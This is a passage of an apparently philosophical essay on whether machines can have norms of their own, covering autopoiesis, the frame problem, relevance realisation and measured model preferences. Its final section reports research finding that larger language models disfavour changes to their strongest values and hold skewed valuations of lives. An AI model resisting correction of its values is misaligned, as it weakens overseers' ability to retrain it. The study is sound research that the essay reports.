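Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that autopoiesis alone can't explain how an organism's situation could be better or worse from its own point of view, because a system either is producing itself or isn't. Suppose a bacterium needs an energy reserve of at least 20 units to keep its chemistry going. One bacterium has 80 units, and another has 25 and is losing five a minute. Both are producing themselves, so they are equally autopoietic, although the second has about a minute to live. It might die without anything in it having responded to the decline.

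A system's viability is the range of conditions in which it can keep itself going, which in this example means a reserve of 20 or more. Di Paolo adds a requirement that he calls adaptivity. An adaptive organism approaching the limit can distinguish changes that take it closer from changes that take it further away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. An adaptive bacterium might start searching for sugar more actively when its reserve fell to 40. He describes such an action as having phases: the organism senses that things are getting worse, a mechanism starts up and reverses the trend, and then the mechanism switches off.

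Adaptivity also allows for mistakes. If the bacterium swims towards an artificial sweetener that it senses as sugar but can't digest, it has made a mistake by the standard of its own metabolism. A bacterium that never regulated anything could still die, but we would have less reason to call anything it did a mistake.

Regulation without self-production isn't enough either. A heating controller responds to a worsening trend in time by turning on the boiler well before the pipes freeze, but its own continued existence doesn't depend on keeping the house warm. On this account, a system has norms of its own only if it both has to keep itself going and regulates what it does accordingly.

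### What makes something an agent

Barandiaran and colleagues build these ideas into a definition of agency with three conditions. Individuality requires that the system itself, not an observer, draws the boundary between it and its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry requires that the system at least sometimes adjusts how it interacts with its environment. A gliding bird meets this condition, although the wind mostly carries it, because it steers with small movements of its wings. Normativity requires that the adjustment serves a norm that comes from the system, so that the system can fail to meet it. A planet doesn't satisfy this condition because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

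They apply the conditions to several cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
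| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is acting as an agent. The answers apply to particular interactions, so the kitten would also be acting as an agent if it crawled over to its mother.

The condition of individuality includes a test that bears on Abel and colleagues' worry about where to draw a system's boundary. Each part of a system is a process that needs at least one of the other parts, supports at least one of them, and would run down in isolation. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that without such a test, an observer has to draw the system's boundary, a second observer has to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on without end. But they admit that their account of interactional asymmetry still leaves some choices to modellers, so an opponent could still use those choices to argue that agency depends on a frame of reference.

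The cleaning robot does well on part of this test. Its battery powers the motors that carry it to the charger, which refills the battery. Neither process would last long without the other. But the loop is small, since the robot's casing and chips would survive for years in a cupboard without it. More importantly, the robot's score of +1 per item has nothing to do with keeping the loop going. If the designers ended the run when the battery died, the robot could maximise its score by collecting rubbish until then. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems which only optimise an externally fixed function should not be treated as models of agency.

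On their account, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because processes other than chemical reactions, such as patterns of brain activity, habits and social customs, might sustain one another in the right way. For example, a person who runs every morning sleeps better and wakes earlier, which makes it easier to keep running, and a week of late nights threatens the routine. If norms can come from a network of habits, a machine might have them without a metabolism.

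### Natural ends and imposed ends

Aristotle drew a similar line between living things and artefacts, and *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies it to AI. On this view, natural things have a source of change and rest within themselves. An oak feeds itself, grows and produces more oaks because of what it is. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but its purpose of being slept on comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie classes advanced AI systems as artefacts because their ends come from design, training and use, even if they have complicated internal feedback and can modify themselves. An AI system may also have several imposed ends at different levels, and these can conflict, as when a company builds a service on a model that someone else trained for another purpose.

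This describes the cleaning robot well. But a standard's outside origin doesn't show that it isn't the system's own, and neither does the contrast between oaks and beds if it is only about who made what. Suppose biologists assembled a bacterium from simple chemicals, choosing every part. It would be an artefact, but it would need sugar for the same reason as any other bacterium, and it would fall apart without it.

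López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that building a fully autonomous cell from scratch remains out of reach. Their version of the contrast between organisms and artefacts is more useful here because it is about what an end does now. The function of a hammer or a thermostat depends on a user or designer, whereas an organism's parts have functions because they help to maintain the organism that keeps them working. For example, a heart pumps blood to the lungs and the gut, which supply what the heart needs to keep pumping. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this as one sign among several, and don't think it is enough by itself to separate every organism from every possible machine.

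### Giving a machine needs

Engineers could try to give a machine something like hunger, using the mathematics in Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain how an animal's brain connects its bodily needs with what it learns to do, but engineers could also use their reward function to train a robot.

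The state of the body is a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, and each has a set point, the value at which it should be. The further the body is from its set points, the greater its drive:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current value of the first quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m control how strongly the drive responds to larger deviations. The reward for an action is the drive before the action minus the drive after it.

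If temperature is the only variable, with a set point of 37 degrees and n and m both equal to 1, the drive is 3 at 34 degrees and 1 at 36, so warming from 34 to 36 earns a reward of 2. Warming another 2 degrees, to 38, earns nothing, because the body is still 1 degree from the set point. The value of warmth therefore depends on the body's state, whereas the cleaning robot gets a point for a piece of rubbish in any circumstances.

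With other settings, the same correction brings a larger reward when the deviation is larger. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its deviation. Warming up by one degree then gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5 at 34 degrees and 1 − 0 = 1 at 36, much as an animal will work harder for the same piece of food when it is hungrier.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if future rewards count for less than present ones, a policy that maximises total reward also minimises the total deviation from the set points, with later deviations discounted too. The result depends on discounting because, without it, going from 37 degrees to 40 and back brings rewards of −3 and +3, which add up to 0, the same as staying put. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an immediate return leaves the system 0.3 worse off, and a return ten steps after the first change leaves it about 1.95 worse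 off. The system therefore has a reason to avoid overheating, and to cool down quickly if it does overheat.

A drive equal to the number of items on the floor would also stop the cleaning robot from tipping out its bin, because tipping would lose at least as much reward as picking the items up again could gain.

The theory can also explain how an animal might prepare for a problem that hasn't happened yet. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same, because warming up at the signal reduced how far their temperature later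 deviated from normal.

### Whose set point is it?

A designer who builds this into a robot has to choose the set point. If someone types 27 instead of 37, the simulated animal will hold its temperature at 27 just as reliably and collect just as much reward. A real dog whose brain defended a temperature of 27 degrees would soon die, because its heart and enzymes need a temperature much closer to 38. The rest of the dog's body can therefore make its set point wrong, whereas in the simulation only the designer's decision determines what counts as right. If the simulated temperature falls to 10, the program records a loss and keeps running as before.

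Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes machines that monitor things which really do affect their operation, such as energy, heat and strain on their motors. "Interoceptive" means sensing one's own internal condition. Such a machine would have to estimate its condition, keep it within bounds despite disturbances, adjust how it learns or explores as its uncertainty changes, and change its subgoals when its condition drifts. One way to do this subtracts a penalty for poor condition from the reward for the task:

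reward = task reward − λ × penalty

The number λ is the weight given to the machine's condition. Candia-Rivera suggests that this weighting may stop success at the task from making up for severe internal instability, just as an animal's need to survive overrides opportunities. But if λ is fixed and the penalty is finite, success at a valuable enough task will still outweigh it.

Candia-Rivera doesn't claim that such machines would have anything at stake. In his view, their designers impose their objectives on them, and the machines have no existential concern. He uses "meaning" for an engineered kind of relevance that links a machine's circumstances to its internal state and actions.

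Real consequences would make some difference. If the robot's motor burns out at 120 degrees, a designer who sets its temperature limit at 150 has made a mistake, because the motor will fail before it reaches the limit. To that extent the limit resembles the dog's set point. But Ann can replace the motor, and the robot neither made nor maintained the old one. The more the robot has to build and repair its own parts, the less its norms depend on what its designers happened to want. This is roughly the autonomy that Rafiee and Sutton found missing from reinforcement learning.

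### Evolution, bees and rent

If the robot's standard is borrowed because a designer chose it, a bacterium's standard might seem to be borrowed from evolution. Natural selection explains why *E. coli* has sensors for sugar, much as a designer's decision explains why the robot gets a point for rubbish. Jonas's followers can answer that sugar is good for the bacterium because of how its body works today, since a bacterium that formed by accident, with no ancestors, would starve just as quickly.

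The bacterium differs from the robot in that it ceases to exist when it fails by its standard, while the robot only gets a lower score. History can't explain the difference, because a robot that came together by accident would also go on counting rubbish.

*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, by Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), contains another reply to the claim that only living things can have motives of their own. A bacterium's behaviour follows entirely from its state and the forces acting on it, so in this respect it follows rules as much as a computer program does. If mechanical rules prevented things from mattering to a program, they would also prevent things from mattering to bacteria and, Botelho and colleagues think, to people.

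That is a good answer to anyone who thinks life can't be explained mechanistically, but Barandiaran and colleagues don't think that. For them, what matters is that the processes in a bacterium maintain one another.

Botelho and colleagues propose another way a system could come to have concerns. They built a program that starts with no information about its goals and observes its own behaviour. It infers which goals that behaviour would fit and which conditions have to come before others, then treats events as important if they help or hinder those goals. They call the result "cold" meaning because it involves information without feeling. They accept that the goals a system finds in itself need not be what drives it, and that in some designs finding them would have no further effect on behaviour. Such a system would resemble the robot that prints its opinion every morning and then tips out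 its bin. A design that lets the program adopt the goals it finds avoids this problem, but a goal's fit with past behaviour is poor evidence that the goal is good.

Organisms that sacrifice themselves are a harder problem for the argument from survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die within weeks. If an animal's norms came only from the need to keep itself going, the sting and the journey would be mistakes, yet they look like examples of bees and salmon functioning well.

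One could say that the self-maintaining system is the colony, and that the bee serves it as a skin cell serves a body. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for self-maintaining systems nested inside one another. But this reply doesn't cover salmon, which have no colony. Aristotle counted producing another of the same kind among the basic functions of living things. That fits salmon very well, but it means the norm no longer comes from the individual's need to stay in existence.

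People can starve themselves for a cause, which seems to count against linking norms to self-maintenance. The better reply is that a hunger striker is maintaining something other than her body. Weber and Varela hold that an animal isn't autopoietic in the same way as a single cell, and that its autonomy depends on its nervous system. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise say that an animal's need to keep its habits and behaviour coherent can govern what it does, independently of what it needs to survive. This reply keeps the link between norms and self-maintenance but drops the requirement of staying alive, which makes it harder to exclude machines on principle.

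Software can also depend on its own upkeep. For example, a program could hire out cleaning robots to pay the rent on the computer it runs on, and the landlord would delete it if it couldn't pay. Its computing would earn the money that keeps it running, which is a loop of the kind that Barandiaran and colleagues describe. The landlord could decide to waive the rent, whereas a bacterium without food starves because of its chemistry, whatever anyone decides. But a technician could decide to put sugar in the bacterium's dish, and people don't conclude that hunger is unreal because someone might bring food.

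Like autopoiesis, this dependence would not be enough without regulation. A program that ignored its bank balance until the landlord deleted it would have no more concern for its future than Di Paolo's unresponsive cell. A program that watched the balance and took extra work when money ran low might do so only because it couldn't clean any more rooms once deleted. Staying in existence would then be a means to the objective its designers gave it. But if it would also give up cleaning and take up bookkeeping to pay the rent, an observer would have some reason to say that its upkeep had become the standard, and that cleaning had been a means of meeting it.

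The program would still depend less on its own activity than a bacterium does. Its code doesn't decay while it waits, and a backup could restore it after deletion, whereas a bacterium has to rebuild the parts that do the rebuilding. The biologist Johannes Jaeger has made a broader case against artificial agency, but the paying program suggests that dependence on one's own activity comes in degrees, and that machines could depend on theirs more than they do now.

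### Can a bacterium ask whether survival is worth it?

If Jonas and his successors are right about bacteria, a bacterium has a standard of its own, but like the planning robot, it can't judge that standard. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps it alive, and nothing in the bacterium could count as a reason against staying alive.

Organisms revise some of their standards. During an infection, a person's body may raise its temperature set point from 37 degrees to 39, and she shivers until she reaches the new temperature. Her body is more flexible than the simulated animal, whose set point is fixed at 37. But fever helps the body fight the infection, so the body has changed a lesser standard for the sake of survival.

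López-Díaz and Gershenson recognise a stronger kind of change. They distinguish four things that a system may have:

- autonomy, which is the ability to regenerate the structures that keep it working
- goal-directedness, a tendency to maintain the conditions it needs
- agency, which involves anticipating what may happen and adjusting its dealings with the environment in advance
- open-endedness, the ability to rebuild what it senses, what it can do and the norms that define its future viability

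An open-ended system would not be limited to the norms it started with, but it could change a norm without judging it to be faulty. If a line of bacteria evolves the ability to digest a new sugar, that sugar becomes good for them, though no bacterium has judged the old diet inadequate.

Jonas didn't think bacteria could reflect on their lives. Suhrkamp's description of his book *The Phenomenon of Life* mentions an ascending scale of perception and freedom of action, with human thought and moral responsibility at the top. So he can accept that a bacterium has only the beginnings of a standpoint. But he needs to explain how human thought and responsibility grow out of those beginnings, and his view of value makes this harder to explain. As Weber and Varela present it, saying yes to one's continued existence is the "mother-value of all values". Yet people sometimes choose not to go on living,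 as when an elderly man refuses further dialysis because it would leave him too exhausted to enjoy his family's company. He is judging survival by what it would allow him to do. If all his values got their authority from survival, it would be hard to see how they could give him a reason to refuse it.

A more modest claim is that needs provide the first materials for judgement. A fox that finds food beside a sleeping dog is both hungry and in danger, and it can't meet both needs by doing more of the same thing. A creature with several needs has to settle conflicts among them, and one that can also think about its needs may come to ask which should take priority. A system with a single score never faces that problem. On this view, life makes the ability to evaluate a standard useful and gives it needs to weigh, but doesn't provide the ability itself.

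This plausibly explains how animals and people came to have standpoints, but it doesn't show that every standpoint must come about in the same way. A botanist may care whether a rare orchid survives after her death. The orchid's survival can do nothing for hers, so if the concern is her own, that is because she endorses it, plans around it and would defend it against criticism. A defender of Jonas could say that she would never have cared about anything if she hadn't first been a hungry baby. That may be true, but it only explains where her concern came from. If a value that comes from parents can become their child's own, a value that comes from living people might become a machine's own, even if the machine is not alive.

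## Can a computation work out what is relevant?

A machine that had taken on the botanist's concern for a rare orchid would still have to notice what affected the plant. A dry spring might matter, or a new car park uphill, or the retirement of the one farmer who never mowed that field, but thousands of other facts about the area would not. Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter, and the machine couldn't stop to consider everything it knew. Some philosophers and biologists think that no computation can pick out what matters in this way, and that living things can do it only because they are alive.

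### Painting a box and moving it

The difficulty first appeared as a technical problem in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules to illustrate it: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. A program with these rules paints a red box blue and moves it from the house to the garden. It can prove that the box is now in the garden, but it can't prove that the box is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move.

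Programmers can add rules, known as frame axioms, specifying what each action doesn't change. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program that covered 100 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 20,000 of these axioms. It would be better to have one general rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. This rule has exceptions that nobody has thought of yet, such as moving the box into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express it, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow this, and the narrow frame problem is now more or less solved.

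By then philosophers were also using the name "frame problem" for a much wider problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the wider versions only superficially related to McCarthy and Hayes's original. That may be fair, but the name doesn't affect how hard the wider problem is.

### The robot and the bomb

Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, introduces the frame problem with a story about three robots. R1's only task is to fend for itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and it explodes. R1 knew the bomb was there, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.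 The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and the bomb goes off while it is still listing implications to ignore.

R2D1 fails because it has to consider a fact to label it irrelevant. Checking a million facts at a thousandth of a second each would take it almost 17 minutes. Dennett concludes that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". More accurate knowledge would not help. He imagines giving R1D1 the exact probability of everything that might follow from its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find that number among all the others, such as the 0.999996 probability that the room will contain no live elephants.

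One shortcut is to update only the facts that an action directly concerns. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard would update only its records of the cup and the cupboard. This usually works, but if there is a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of where the spoon is will be out of date. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there is no way to say in advance which facts an action might affect, because anything could turn out to be relevant. The main difficulty is working out which facts are relevant, not retrieving them quickly. In the encyclopedia's example, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but something has to work out first that bananas and mandolins bear on the question.

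### Does relevance require someone who cares?

The philosopher John Haugeland, interviewed by Costas Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, gives an example from 1960. A program has to translate "The box was in the pen" into a language with different words for a playpen and a fountain pen. A typical box would fit in a playpen but not in a fountain pen, but a program that stores thousands of facts about boxes and pens has to discover that size is relevant. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny, and the pen could be a fountain pen after all.

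Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested giving programs "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a birthday party, and list the facts that normally matter in them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. It would need another frame to specify which features of the scene to look at, and so on without end. Rules about relevance seem to have the same problem. In an example from the University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), the weeds beside a racetrack normally have no bearing on who will win, but goldenrod does if the jockey is allergic to it. A programmer could add a rule for allergic jockeys, but would then need rules about when that rule applied.

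Dreyfus thinks that people avoid the regress because their needs, interests and bodies already organise what they perceive, so they never start from neutral facts. Someone who wants to leave a room goes through the door without first listing its properties. Haugeland makes the related point that a scientist has to "give a damn" whether her theory conflicts with her observations, since otherwise the conflict would give her no reason to do anything.

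Caring may explain why something matters to someone, but not how they notice it. A devoted father can fail to see that the medicine cupboard is open. R1's only task was to look after itself, but the bomb still destroyed it. If Dennett had added that R1 desperately wanted to survive, it would still have needed a way to connect the wagon with the bomb.

According to Dreyfus, people make such connections through practice. They learn to tell situations apart more and more finely and to respond to each kind in its own way, without any stored list of facts. This is also a fair description of what training does to a neural network. His regress is a serious problem for programs that look up rules about which rules to use, but much less of one for systems that have learned to respond to a scene directly. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968, Daily Papert), the computer scientist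 Seymour Papert complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

### Small worlds and large worlds

In 2012 the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues used the term "relevance realisation" for the process by which an agent singles out what matters in a situation. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) compares relevance with biological fitness. Just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment, no feature matters in every situation. Relevance also depends on the agent. Water is like syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has to drill its way through, but a porpoise in the same water hardly notices how thick it is.

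Vervaeke's group therefore tried to explain how agents find what is relevant, rather than list what is relevant. They proposed that agents keep shifting effort between competing strategies. Someone who has lost her keys might search the hall table thoroughly, then give up on it and glance into every room. Neither strategy is always better, but she can tell how well each is working and adjust.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist Jaeger argues that computers never face this problem, because they exist in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem has a definite starting point, a definite target and a limited set of steps that might connect them. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems are not so clearly defined.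 For example, someone sorting out a spare room has no list of the arrangements that would count as success.

The 2024 paper builds on this distinction. Its main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm can only work on a well-defined problem.
2. The world does not come divided into well-defined problems.
3. So before an algorithm can start, something has to turn a vague situation into a defined problem by selecting the relevant features.
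4. An algorithm can't make that selection, because it would need a defined set of possibilities to search, something would have to select those, and so on without end.
5. Organisms can make it, because they have to keep themselves alive, and this makes some things good for them and others bad.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate parts of this process. They claim only that no algorithm can capture all of it.

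### Testing the steps

The claim that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem is true in one sense. The cleaning robot's network might take in the brightness of 10,000 points in a camera image and produce a motor command, and every calculation in between is exact. The engineers also gave it a defined problem, which was to score well on their training images. Nobody has defined "rubbish", but training on that problem can make a robot fairly good at recognising it. The robot may even pick up a crisp packet in a design that did not exist when it was trained, though it can also make mistakes, such as picking up a white sock. Nobody can prove that an algorithm always solves a problem that has no exact definition, but it may still solve the problem most of the time, about as often as people do.

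A system doesn't need a list of everything that might ever be relevant, even though it is almost certainly true that nobody could write one and that the world doesn't come divided into defined problems. For example, a sock changes the image from the robot's camera even though the camera's designers never thought about socks.

The regress in the fourth step arises only if every selection requires a search through possible selections. Jaeger and colleagues' own example suggests that this isn't so. They say that a bacterium swimming towards sugar shows basic relevance realisation, and they describe its response as an automatism inherited from its ancestors. Natural selection gave the bacterium a response to sugar, so it doesn't have to consider which chemicals to pay attention to, and the regress ends. Training might end the regress for a network in the same way, by giving it responses to the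 features that usually matter.

They could answer that people set up the training, whereas evolution had no designer and no fixed set of possibilities to search. The two abilities do differ in origin, but the bacterium isn't evolving as it swims, and a short program could reproduce its rule for when to tumble. They could also say that the rule counts as relevance realisation only in something whose life depends on it. Then the argument depends entirely on its final step, about staying alive, and the regress adds nothing. The need to survive may well give a bacterium a standard of its own, but R1's fate suggests that a system can have a need without being able to notice what is relevant to it.

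Jaeger and colleagues also draw a comparison with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The comparison supports their modest claim that no fixed model will capture everything about the world. It doesn't show that organisms do any better, since a bacterium detects very little of its surroundings and people regularly overlook things that matter to them.

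### Attention and borrowed relevance

Language models select what is relevant partly through a calculation called attention. When a model processes a word, each attention head gives the earlier words scores s₁, s₂ and so on, according to how well they match what it has learned to look for. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

The higher a word's weight, the more it contributes to the model's reading of the current word. In a toy version of Haugeland's example, the model is processing "pen", and the scores are 4 for "microfilm", 2 for "box" and 0 for "the". The weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so "microfilm" has by far the most influence. Without the first sentence, which contains "microfilm", the weight for "box" would be 0.88. Training produced the scores, so no programmer had to write a rule about microfilm.

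Standard attention scores every earlier word, including the irrelevant ones. In this respect it resembles R2D1, but it needs only a little arithmetic for each word and can do much of it at once. By contrast, what the model learned in training is spread through the network's parameters, and the network does the same fixed amount of arithmetic however much it learned about elephants. It never has to go through its knowledge of elephants item by item and label it irrelevant, which is much of what Dennett asked for.

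A language model probably gets much of its skill at judging relevance from text by people who had already decided what was worth mentioning. People who write about lost microfilm, for example, tend to mention boxes and leave out the number of legs on the table. A critic might say that the model has therefore only borrowed its sense of relevance. But children also learn what matters from adults, and their judgement still counts as judgement when they apply it to something new. The same should go for a model that finds the one unusual setting that is crashing a user's program, if nobody has written about that combination of settings before.

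A system can also learn what is relevant without human examples. DQN learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score, and had to learn which parts of the screen mattered. People supplied the score, and so decided the goal, but they did not specify what was relevant to it.

### Relevance realisation as a working method

In September 2026 researchers at the University of Washington turned Vervaeke's theory into software for answering questions about large collections of documents. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) explains their method, R3Con, using the question of how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and other documents by people who each know only part of the story. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the wheel of a ship. In the ship's log,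 the captain writes that he will tie his hands to the wheel. A reader must combine the two to tell that the captain is one of the victims.

R3Con has a language model summarise what each document contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document alongside the first summaries of the others, so that it can pick up details that had seemed unimportant. It doesn't see its earlier summary of the document it is rereading, in case it misread the document the first time. Next, it designs a table or other structure to suit the question, fills it in from the documents, and writes code to work out the answer. Theologitis and colleagues compared R3Con with nine other methods, and only R3Con found all 13 of Dracula's victims.

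They then tested it on two sets of harder questions, using the same small open model for R3Con and nearly all its rivals. On CorpusQA, where a question can depend on hundreds of documents, R3Con answered 70.6% correctly and the best of the nine rivals 50.8%. On Loong the figures were 37.4% and 29.0%. R3Con's score on CorpusQA fell to 52.6% without the rounds of summarising and to 63.2% without the structuring stage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used the much stronger model Sonnet 5 and scored 70% on CorpusQA, only about a point below R3Con, but it cost $1,625 to run, compared with $439 for R3Con.

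These results show that a computer can usefully revise its estimate of what is relevant as it gets more information. They give weaker support to relevance realisation, the theory behind the method, because an engineer who had never heard of it might also have thought of reading everything twice. Someone always gives R3Con the question, and it avoids the hardest part of Dennett's problem by examining every document in full before deciding what to leave out.

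### The predictions and what happened next

In 2023 Jaeger listed seven ingredients of general intelligence. He thought algorithms could handle reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, but not the other four: using common sense, setting their own goals, dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon.

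A computer's success in mathematics isn't necessarily evidence against him, because he had included intricate proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms beat people. A conjecture has an exact statement, and a proof either establishes it or doesn't. But finding a difficult proof usually requires deciding which intermediate results are worth proving, and often requires finding a new way to represent the problem, which he had said algorithms couldn't do.

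Software is a harder case for Jaeger, because the work often starts with a vague request. Someone might ask an AI agent to find out why customers are giving up at the checkout page and fix the problem. That request doesn't define a set of possible solutions, so the agent has to decide which of several thousand files to open, which warnings to ignore and what would count as a fix. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is difficult to see how they could do this without turning vague problems into definite ones.

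Other evidence is more favourable to Jaeger. R3Con beat coding agents, which could decide for themselves how to go through the documents. Theologitis and colleagues report that all of these agents missed connections needed to answer the Dracula question. Even the best of them did not link the corpse at the wheel to the captain's plan to tie his hands. Jaeger's view would lead us to expect this sort of weakness. But R3Con made the link with the same language model, after rereading the documents in light of one another, so the agents' failure looks more like the result of a poor method than a problem no algorithm could fix.

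### Which goals are relevant?

Jaeger still holds this view in *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired. He grants that current AI is intelligent if intelligence means solving problems. But he denies that it can judge which problems are worth solving, because nothing is good or bad for a machine that doesn't have to work to stay in existence. He allows that a machine with a radically different design might be able to make that judgment.

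This is a better objection than the one about ill-defined problems, because finding what is relevant to a goal is a different task from finding which goals are relevant. If Ann has fallen and can't get up, and the cleaning robot still gets +1 for each item it collects, the robot will treat her as an obstacle. If engineers make it better at finding what is relevant to its score, it will plan a route around her sooner.

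To stop cleaning because Ann has fallen, the robot would need another goal, such as her safety, and a way for events to give that goal priority. Engineers could build this by having the robot multiply each goal's importance by the chance that it needs attention now, then pursue the goal with the highest score. Suppose cleaning has an importance of 1 and always needs attention, so it scores 1. Ann's safety has an importance of 10, but on an ordinary day the chance that she needs help is close to zero, so the robot cleans. When the camera suggests an 80% chance that she is hurt, her safety scores 8 and the robot calls for help. This is a crude version of the shifting of effort that Vervaeke's group described, and it is plainly a computation.

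The robot has selected the goal that matters now, but only from goals it already had, and by a formula it can't evaluate. Jaeger's bacterium is no less limited. When it meets sugar and poison together, it can respond to both but can't judge whether staying alive is worth the effort. Judging whether a goal deserves any weight at all is harder than what either of them does.

Haugeland was confident that computers could never work out what is relevant. He said that people can refuse to follow a rule because they see that they ought not to, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He called it absurd and even vile to reply that a person who refuses is only following a higher-priority rule of her own. But a person who refuses an order isn't disobeying her brain chemistry, and a language model can likewise turn down a request while its software runs exactly as written.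 The fact that the software ran as written therefore doesn't settle whether the model refused because it judged that the goal was bad.

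## Do today's language models judge the objectives they are given?

Suppose someone asks a language model to write 20 fake reviews for a café, and the model declines, explaining that fake reviews deceive customers. Unlike the cleaning robot, it has produced a judgement on the objective and acted in line with it. But people have often written that fake reviews deceive customers, and developers reward models for declining such requests, so the model might have given the same explanation without weighing anything.

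Some findings would make it more likely that a model's judgement is a standpoint and not just learned text. The model should judge the same request in the same way when someone rewords it. Its judgement should affect what it does, even when nobody asks for its opinion. It should also sometimes depart from what training rewarded, because a judgement that always matches the reward may show only that the training worked. None of these is enough alone. A recorded message is consistent too, a thermostat's setting affects the boiler, and a faulty model may depart from its training at random.

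### Turning choices into numbers

Researchers often begin by measuring what a model prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two events at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option would choose each event half the time and count as indifferent.

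A model's answers to the same question can vary, so they fitted the answers with a Thurstonian model, a statistical method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each event as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.2, while a free umbrella has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root of 0.36 is also 0.6, so z is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Researchers then check them against choices that they held back. If the predictions are good, a single ranking accounts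 for most of what the language model chooses.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that the choices of larger models fitted a single ranking better. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

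Some of the rankings are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. OpenAI probably did not reward this on purpose, so the preference seems to be independent of the developers' aims, though it may still come from the training text. The rankings of models from different companies became more similar as the models got larger, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

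Mazeika and colleagues also tested models' preferences about having their values changed. If a model preferred x to y, they described a future in which it preferred y to x, and measured the utility of that future as they would for any other event. The larger the model, the more it tended to disfavour reversals of its strongest preferences compared with reversals of weak ones. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect this of a system that maximises a utility function, but one would also expect it of a system that had learned from text by people who dread losing their deepest convictions. The models only chose between descriptions, so, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

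### Small changes to the choice

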